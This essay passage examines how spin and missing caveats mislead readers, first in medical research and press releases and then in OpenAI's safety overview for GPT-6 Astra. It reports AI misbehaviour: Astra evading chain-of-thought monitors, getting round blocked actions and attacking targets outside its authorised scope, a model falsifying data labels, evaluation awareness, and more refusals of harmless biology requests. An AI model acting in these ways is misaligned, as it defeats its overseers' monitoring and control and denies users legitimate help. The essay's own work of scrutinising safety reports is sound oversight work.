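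These trials treat the version without spin as the standard for a correct reading, which Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) give a reason to doubt in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*. They wrote four abstracts about an invented trial of two back pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. Two abstracts gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance, and two gave 0.04. One abstract in each pair contained spin.

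The 297 readers, most of them students in health subjects, then rated their agreement that Naranex is better than Bulofil, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The table gives the median ratings.

| Result | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant (p = 0.06) | 1 | 6 |
| Significant (p = 0.04) | 7 | 7 |

Spin shifted the median answer by five points when the result was not significant. It had no visible effect when the result was significant, but readers of the plain version had already given the highest possible answer, so the scale could not have shown an increase.

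The first column is more surprising. The evidence was almost identical in the two cases, and a fair answer to either would be somewhere in the middle. Yet at least three-quarters of the readers who saw "no statistically significant difference" disagreed as strongly as the scale allowed. They treated a failure to establish a benefit as proof that there was none, even though the sentence that misled them contained no spin. "No significant uplift" can lead readers to make the same mistake about the laboratory trial with novices. Giving readers the caveat in technical language may replace one wrong conclusion with another.

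The experiment used only one invented abstract, so other wording might produce a smaller effect. About a quarter of participants did not finish.

### From press release to news story

Most people read about research in the news, so their conclusions depend partly on what journalists received. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 41 medical trials from abstract to press release to news. For 16 of the 17 trials with spin in the abstract, the press release and the news also contained spin. Of the 24 trials without spin in the abstract, only 3 had it in the press release, and the news about those 3 repeated it.

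*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) studied the same link on a larger scale. It compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories, and found that news stories were much more likely to be exaggerated when the press releases were. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) found the association again in material from 2014 and 2015.

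Caveats also seem to carry over from press releases to news stories. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner and colleagues combined 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories. The odds that a story contained a caveat about cause and effect were 9.5 times as high if the press release had one. If 5% of stories included such a caveat when the press release did not, about 33% would include one when it did, so most would still omit it.

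All of this is observational. An exciting finding might tempt the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate independently, and a careful university might deal with careful journalists. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to rule out such explanations by experiment. They took 312 press releases from nine press offices and assigned them at random to four groups:

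- 89 served as controls.
- 64 were to have a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence.
- 79 were to include an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause.
- 80 were to have both changes.

According to The Psychologist, news headlines were more accurate when the press releases were, and there was no evidence that accurate press releases attracted less coverage. Although the study was a randomised trial, the researchers explain in an article for Medical Xpress (2019) that most of the findings come from observational analyses and cannot show a direct effect of press releases on the news. The findings therefore have much the same weakness as the earlier studies, although journalists probably do copy a good deal from press releases, since they read them before writing.

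*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that press releases overstated causation less often after the 2014 study. The drop suggests that press officers can change their habits, though its timing does not prove that the study was responsible.

### Whether caveats put readers off

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) suspected that caveats are rare partly because press officers and journalists expect readers to misunderstand them or lose interest. They cite a count in which only 62 of 428 British press releases (14%) and 107 of 607 resulting news stories (18%) carried a suitable caveat about cause and effect. The rate was no lower in the news stories, so most of the missing caveats were probably already absent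 from the press releases.

In the first of four experiments, 164 people each read nine short science stories. One reported that testosterone reduces people's ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. Some people saw the story alone, some saw it with a sentence about the need for more research, and others also read that the task was simple and did not capture every part of the skill. One group then judged how confident the researchers were in their findings, and another judged how interesting the stories were.

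Across the first three experiments, people judged stories with caveats to be more cautious but no less interesting or comprehensible. The fourth experiment was a mock newsroom in which journalism students chose which press releases to publish. Neither caveats nor qualifying words in the headlines made a difference to their judgements of newsworthiness. The students rarely gave the caveat as a reason for rejecting a press release.

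This is good evidence that one or two sentences of caution will not drive readers away. It is weaker evidence about longer lists of caveats, which might still obscure the main result, and the participants were students, not working journalists who have to satisfy an editor. Bott and colleagues also mention an earlier observational study by Schat and colleagues in which press releases with caveats received slightly less coverage, so a small loss of coverage is possible.

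The experiments show less about what readers believed. Asking readers how confident the researchers were shows whether readers noticed the caution, but not what they concluded about testosterone. A reader could recognise that the researchers were being careful and still be convinced that the hormone makes people less perceptive.

Research on corrections gives some reason to expect this. In one set of experiments that Bott and colleagues describe, people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. Readers may likewise form a view before they reach a caveat at the end of a story, which is where all the caveats in the first experiment appeared. The comparison is only suggestive, because a caveat limits a claim without withdrawing it, but it is a reason to put the caveat in the same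 sentence as the result.

### From treatments to AI risk

None of the trials above used a system card or a risk report, so applying their results to AI safety requires judgement about which differences matter.

Policy staff, journalists and engineers know different things from the patients and clinicians in these trials. Spin moved patients' ratings by about two points and the cancer clinicians' by less than one. This may be because expertise protects readers, or because the patients read news stories while the clinicians read abstracts, which usually give the design, sample size and effect size. Boutron and colleagues offer both explanations, but their trials cannot separate them. An engineer who has run hacking tests will know to ask about the number of attempts. A policy adviser may respond more like the patients, and so may the same engineer when reading about virology.

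A risk verdict also differs from a treatment effect, because a summary may give the verdict without the score or the rule behind it. The Japanese doctors could discount an overstated conclusion because they could see the result, but someone who reads only the verdict has no result to check it against. This suggests that missing caveats could do more harm in AI safety than in medicine.

The spin in the medical trials always made a treatment look better, so the trials also cannot show how strongly people react when a missing caveat makes a model look more dangerous. Readers might react more strongly to "Heron took over a company network" than to an exaggerated drug benefit, or they might dismiss the claim as hype.

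Most of the trials measured opinions a few minutes after reading, and the volunteers had nothing at stake. People's decisions can differ from their opinions, and few studies have examined decisions. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review that predates most of the trials described here, found that only 2 of 35 reports on spin had examined its effect on readers, and only one of those had examined an actual decision. An official deciding whether to restrict a model would normally have more time, colleagues to consult and perhaps the full report.

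### Readers who distrust the author

People reading a developer's own safety summary know that the company wants to sell the model, and may discount its claims. If they discount them heavily enough, a missing caveat might not make them overconfident. The spin trials are a poor test of this because the researchers often hid identifying details. In the news trials, for instance, they removed the names of the outlet, the journalist and the drug.

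The trials do offer some evidence about suspicion in general. In the 2014 trial, the clinicians who read spin rated the research as less rigorous but the treatment as more beneficial, though the averages do not show whether the same people did both. In the Japanese trial, readers were suspicious of the overstated conclusions and did not believe in the treatment any more strongly. Doubting a text may therefore protect readers mainly when the text also gives them the information to correct it.

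Readers can also distrust summaries that deserve trust. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the Japanese data, treating a validity rating below 5 as a rejection. Its counts give the following results.

| Doctors | Rejected overstated conclusions | Rejected sound conclusions |
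|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 67% | 50% |
| Had not | 49% | 40% |

Doctors with research experience rejected more of the overstated conclusions than other doctors did, but they also rejected more of the accurate ones, about half of them. They were somewhat better at telling the two apart, with rejection rates that differed by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for the other doctors. Attending a workshop on evaluating medical evidence made no detectable difference to how often doctors caught an overstatement. Only about 11% of the invited doctors responded, and they were probably keener readers of research than most doctors.

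For the same reason, general distrust is a poor substitute for the missing caveat. In the earlier example, a negative result left about a 2% chance that Heron had the dangerous ability if the test was sensitive, and about 15% if it was weak. A suspicious reader who assumes 10% in both cases will overestimate the risk after the sensitive test and underestimate it after the weak one.

A direct experiment would give AI policy staff, journalists and engineers the same safety summary with one caveat present or absent, name the developer for half of the readers, and ask for a decision as well as a rating. Some versions should omit a reassuring caveat and others an alarming one. Recruiting enough readers would be difficult. Shinohara and colleagues put the effect in the 2014 trial at 0.24 standard deviations, and a simple two-group comparison would need about 730 readers to have a 90% chance of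 detecting an effect that small. Testing each profession separately would require that many readers from each.

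## How to check a summary against the full results

If the full results are public, a reader who distrusts a summary can check them instead of guessing how much to discount it. The source document often contains the missing caveat, and a fairly mechanical search will find it.

### The procedure

1. Split the summary into single claims. A sentence that joins two results with "and" contains two claims, and one may hold while the other fails.
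2. Find the passage, table or chart behind each claim. Search the source document for the numbers first, then for any distinctive words.
3. List the caveats there by type (safeguards, setting, elicitation and the others described earlier). Read the notes under the tables and any list of limitations, which may be many pages from the result.
4. Apply the restoration test by putting each missing caveat back into the claim.
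5. Look for adverse results that the summary never mentions. Search for words such as "regression", "lower" and "limitations", and read every outside evaluator's section in full.
6. Check the dates of both texts and read the change log, if there is one.
7. Record every claim you could not trace. Such a claim may be true, but the source document gives you no reason to believe it.

The first four steps start from the summary, so they can find missing caveats only for results the summary mentions. The fifth starts from the source document, so it can find results the writer left out. Someone short of time should check the claims that matter to their decision, and choose them before opening the source document so that an interesting mismatch doesn't determine what they check.

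OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is a good document to try this on because it is short and the system card it summarizes is long. The claims below are hand-picked from four of its seven numbered items, so the proportion that fail is not an estimate of the whole overview's reliability.

### Two copies of one summary

The sixth step matters here because the two copies of OpenAI's overview now differ. OpenAI published the overview as a separate page on 3 September 2026 and also printed it as the first chapter of the system card. In the card, the item on alignment ends with a sentence, missing from the separate page, that directs readers to the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces. OpenAI probably added the sentence to the card on 9 September, when it expanded the limitations in the alignment chapter, although the change log does not mention the overview.

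On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured, and added results from slightly revised alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs in the original version of one alignment test and 7.3% in the revised version. Each figure is correct for its version of the test, so a checker should note which version a summary uses.

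### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI uses other AI models to monitor this reasoning for signs of misconduct. Astra's monitorability is how well such a monitor can work out what Astra did.

OpenAI opens the item on monitorability by saying that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim matches the card, where OpenAI calls the decrease substantial and supports it with many tests.

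A later sentence is easier to misread. After explaining that Astra could evade monitors under adversarial conditions, OpenAI adds that "these findings are largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, which gave the model no incentive to evade monitoring, Astra's reasoning was still less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, and monitors that could also see its actions generally did worse too. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that omits the evidence a monitor needs. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the model's reasoning becomes less informative only when it is told to hide something.

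The sentence is defensible if "these findings" means only the findings about evasion. But the same item also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and the ordinary tests support that. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) repeated the explanation a week later, stating that the findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had pushed the model to evade monitoring.

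Adding the ordinary tests back to the overview changes the conclusion for a company that plans to supervise Astra by reading its reasoning, since few of its staff will ever tell the model to hide anything. The overview also omits some reassuring details. The gap between the models narrows when Astra reasons at greater length, and OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are obvious enough for a monitor to catch without seeing any reasoning.

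OpenAI is more careful in the overview than in the card about whether Astra can conceal important reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. In the overview, OpenAI says it has "not seen evidence" of this. In the card, it concludes from one set of tests that Astra cannot do this, then softens the claim to "we do not think it's likely". An outside reader, in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, considers the card's claims about this inability unjustified. That objection is weaker against the overview, where OpenAI reports only that it has not found the behaviour.

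In the fifth step, the reader finds UK AISI's work on the subject, which the overview never mentions. OpenAI reports the institute's estimate that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person up to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could enable it to evade monitoring. But it did not test whether Astra actually succeeds, makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability, and warns that the 30.9-minute estimate may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. Adding the finding to the summary without these limits would make the results seem more alarming than they are.

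### Staying within authorised limits

In the item on alignment, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol, is better at staying within its authorised scope, and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work.

The claim about flags is the easiest to trace. As noted earlier, Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's rate runs from about 31% to 70% of Sol's, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another possible explanation is evaluation awareness, because OpenAI found signs of it in 9.6% of Astra's runs and only 2.8% of Sol's. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so the full results support the claim.

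The number of flags may differ from the number of times each model misbehaved, because OpenAI identified misalignment in this simulation by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought. Two items later in the overview, rather than next to the claim of improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to catch Astra less than half as often as Sol to produce these counts. That seems a large gap for routine coding work, but OpenAI gives no detection rate for the simulation, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

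OpenAI's own tests support the claim about authorised scope. In one test of office work, Astra looked for a way around barriers such as access errors in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In simulated workplaces, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in a misaligned outcome, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. With the instructions that users get by default about when to ask permission, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, so Astra's advantage shrank from a factor of about 5.5 to about 2.7.

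UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks are the adverse result. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The change log records no later addition of these results, so they were presumably in the card on the day OpenAI published the overview. (The 29.2% described earlier comes from UK AISI's later account and presumably from a different set of runs or a different way of counting.)

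On 3 September, a checker would have recorded this as an unfavourable result that the overview omits. The card did not give Sol's result on the same test, so the result did not yet contradict the claim that Astra was better. On 28 September, UK AISI published the comparison described earlier, in which Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. This contradicts the claim for this kind of security work. OpenAI may not have had the comparison when it wrote the overview, but anyone who relies on the overview today needs it.

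OpenAI also left a flattering result out of its summary. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But Apollo had only three days, and Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore believes that the low rates do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Leaving the result out of a short summary was probably better than including it without that warning.

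### Resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI claims that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, and cites "offline tests" among its evidence. OpenAI reports that in one of these tests, which used a fixed set of prompts, Astra refused 97.3% of the biological requests OpenAI classes as high risk, while Sol refused 5.8%. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, and Sol refused 59.0%. The overview omits that attacker models had generated the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which matters a great deal for interpreting these figures.

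The way a tester chooses prompts can make one of two equally robust models look far stronger. Suppose each model fails on its own random 10% of prompts. If the tester collects the prompts that the first model fails on and gives them to both models, the first will fail on all of them and the second on only 10%.

Astra's advantage is probably not an illusion of this kind. OpenAI also tested with attackers that adapt to each model's replies over several turns, which largely avoids the problem, and that differed from the attackers used in training. Astra did better there too. The claim passes because it gives only the direction of the difference, not its size. A journalist who took 5.8% and 97.3% from the card and wrote that Astra is 17 times as resistant would need to include the caveat.

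All these figures describe the model without the extra safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so they don't measure how often users would succeed or represent what users ask.

### Harmful and harmless requests

The last of the seven items includes the claim that Astra achieves a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. A Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. Here it would mean that Astra is safer without being less helpful.

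OpenAI supports the claim with a chart of its results on difficult requests from real use. In biology, however, the card shows a trade-off.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe responses to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: requests for refusal that the model refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
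| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

OpenAI acknowledges "a slight regression in overrefusals" beside its own results, which show unnecessary refusals rising from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio measured a larger increase, from about 1% to 4.7%. A research group that sends the model 1,000 harmless biology questions like SecureBio's could expect about 47 refusals instead of about 10.

The claim that the gain in safety had no downside needed the words "except in biology" to be correct. Many people would accept that downside for the gain in safety, and most users never ask about virology.

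### What the check found

| Claim in the overview | What the check added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorability has decreased | The gap narrows when Astra reasons at length | Passes |
| The findings about monitoring are largely from adversarial tests | Astra's reasoning was also less revealing in ordinary tests | Misleading for anyone who will rely on reading it |
| No evidence of concealed reasoning | OpenAI is less cautious in the card | Passes |
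| About half as many serious flags | The monitor relied on reasoning that has become less revealing | Count passes, but is weaker evidence of good conduct |
| Better at staying within its authorised scope | Out-of-scope attacks in 12% of UK AISI's simulated runs | Misleading for security work |
| More robust to jailbreaks | Fixed prompts made to defeat older models | Passes, but the card's figures exaggerate the size |
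| Pareto improvement on refusals | More refusals of harmless biology requests | Fails for biology |
| Alignment improvements included the composition of the pre-training data | No description of any such change | Not traced |

Pre-training, in the last row, is the first and largest stage of a model's training. OpenAI writes in the card that its alignment work spans the entire training process. That may well be true, but the examples it gives there are about teaching the model rules and judgement. Outsiders also cannot check part of the argument for OpenAI's safeguards, because the full Safeguards Report that informed the decision to release the model is internal.

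### Better habits for authors and publishers

Developers could make most of this searching unnecessary by following the practices below. The evidence for these practices is indirect, because the experiments on readers described earlier used medical and science news, not system cards.

A summary is easier to check when the developer prints the evaluator's own words. OpenAI includes a separate paragraph of limitations after each set of UK AISI's findings and relays Apollo's warning about its low rates. Anthropic likewise printed METR's statement on Mythos 5. Without those passages, the mismatches would have been much harder to find. But they do little for people who read only the overview, which includes none of the three evaluators' findings or caveats.

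Developers could also have evaluators approve any sentence about their work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI had to approve METR's text. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval for its summary, METR would probably have caught the clause that made its preliminary testing sound like confirmation. Approval could not have helped with the Astra overview, which has no sentence about UK AISI to approve. Evaluators would also need a right to object to being left out. Even then, an evaluator that depends on the developer for access to the next model might hesitate to object.

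Linking each claim to the section behind it takes little effort. OpenAI links to particular sections or results in two of the seven items. Links save time in the second step of the procedure but may not help with the fifth, because a writer naturally links a claim to the evidence that supports it. A second link, to the strongest evidence against the claim, would be more useful and would force the author to look for that evidence.

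Correction logs have already been somewhat useful. The Astra card's log shows that OpenAI corrected the health scores, and Anthropic likewise recorded its June correction of "low" to "very low". But the Astra log doesn't preserve the old text. According to one entry, OpenAI removed a chart to reduce confusion, and a reader who wants to know what the chart showed must find an archived copy. A log also doesn't correct copies of the summary elsewhere, including OpenAI's own separate page. A developer could solve that problem by keeping one copy of the summary and linking to it.

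Fixed formats, such as Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards (Evaluation Disclosure Cards) and Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards, offer another way to address the problem. Their main advantage is that readers can see when a field has been left blank. If the Astra overview had included a required line for "results that got worse", OpenAI would have had to mention biology refusals or leave the line visibly blank.

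Neither proposal has yet shown that readers of such cards reach more accurate conclusions. STREAM and Audit Cards, the two checklists described earlier, show only that people can score reports against a fixed list. A format can also encourage writers to fill in sections just to complete them, as with the AI-written model cards whose caveats sections contained invented information.

The best direct evidence about changing what authors write comes from the press release studies described earlier. Most of it is observational, but it suggests focusing on the developer's own front page, because a caveat missing there is unlikely to appear anywhere later.

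### AI models as checkers

Checking a 300-page card takes a person many hours, but a language model can read it in minutes. One reader of the card for Claude Mythos Preview noticed that the newest model scored highest, at 80%, on a chart labelled "Dishonesty rate". The title and context suggested that the chart showed honesty instead. The reader then gave the whole card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether any charts had problems. Opus 4.6 flagged this chart first, along with one on hallucinations that seemed to have the same fault.

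This case is encouraging, but it is only one case. The reader had already found the first chart, suspected a labelling error without being able to confirm it, and did not count the false alarms. A reversed label is also one of the easier faults for a model to find, because it contradicts the text around it. An omitted caveat contradicts nothing, so the checker has to compare the summary with the full results and judge what matters to a reader.

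False alarms are a problem even for a fairly good checker. Suppose 10 of 100 claims in a set of summaries have a material omission, and a model catches 80% of those but flags 20% of the sound claims. It will produce 8 correct flags and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third of its flags will be right. If only one claim in 100 has a material omission, about 4% of the model's flags will be right.

OpenAI's monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and OpenAI reports that every rating of 4 outside synthetic tests has been a false positive. When OpenAI tested a new product built on Astra, people reviewed the one flagged attempt to exploit a planted weakness and found that it was also a false alarm. The monitor can still be useful, but when real cases are rare, a person has to look at each flag before anyone acts on it. The reader of the Mythos Preview card suggests asking the model to rank its concerns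 and checking the top three.

Errors that checkers share are harder to notice. If two checkers each miss 20% of omissions independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% still get past. Models trained on similar text may well overlook the same dull caveats, and a model that wrote a summary may repeat the judgement that led it to drop one. A checker from a different developer might reduce both this overlap and any bias towards the company that wrote the card, though some overlap may remain.

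In Zyskind's experiment, models recognised most of their own overstatements when they checked the source papers separately, so a model may be able to help check a summary. A reviewer can give it one claim at a time, along with the full section behind that claim, and ask it to quote word for word every statement there that limits the claim. The reviewer can then confirm each quotation in seconds with a text search. The reviewer should also ask, in a separate request, for unfavourable results that the summary leaves out, since a model told only to verify sentences may not flag omissions.

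Users can also test the checking model by deleting a material caveat from a summary they know to be sound and seeing whether the model finds the omission. This works like the positive control described earlier. If the model misses several planted omissions, users should not be reassured when it reports no problems.

### What the law requires of a summary

Two texts adopted in 2025 deal directly with published summaries of safety assessments. This section describes them as adopted, so anyone relying on them should check for later amendments and enforcement decisions.

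California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The act does not require the one- or two-page overview at the front of the card or specify which caveats a summary must keep.

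A separate provision, more relevant to omissions, forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. "Misleading" is broader than "false", so the provision could in principle cover a half-truth like the press officer's sentence about Heron. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect many hasty summaries. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Astra overview's claim about refusals of harmless biology questions would fall well outside that definition. Only California's attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

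The act does not give the public or the state a general right to see the full assessments. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted material for five years. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services only summaries of their assessments of risk from using models internally.

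The European Union separates the full version from the public one more clearly. Companies can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety and security chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report for each model that poses systemic risk, with no redactions unless national security law requires them.

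The public gets less than the AI Office does, because signatories agree to publish a summarised version only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That version must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies may remove material that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. An official at the AI Office could therefore carry out the whole procedure above, while an outside reader can compare the public summary only with whatever else the company has published.

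The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The rule covers omissions in what the provider tells the regulator, but it doesn't protect members of the public who read the summary.
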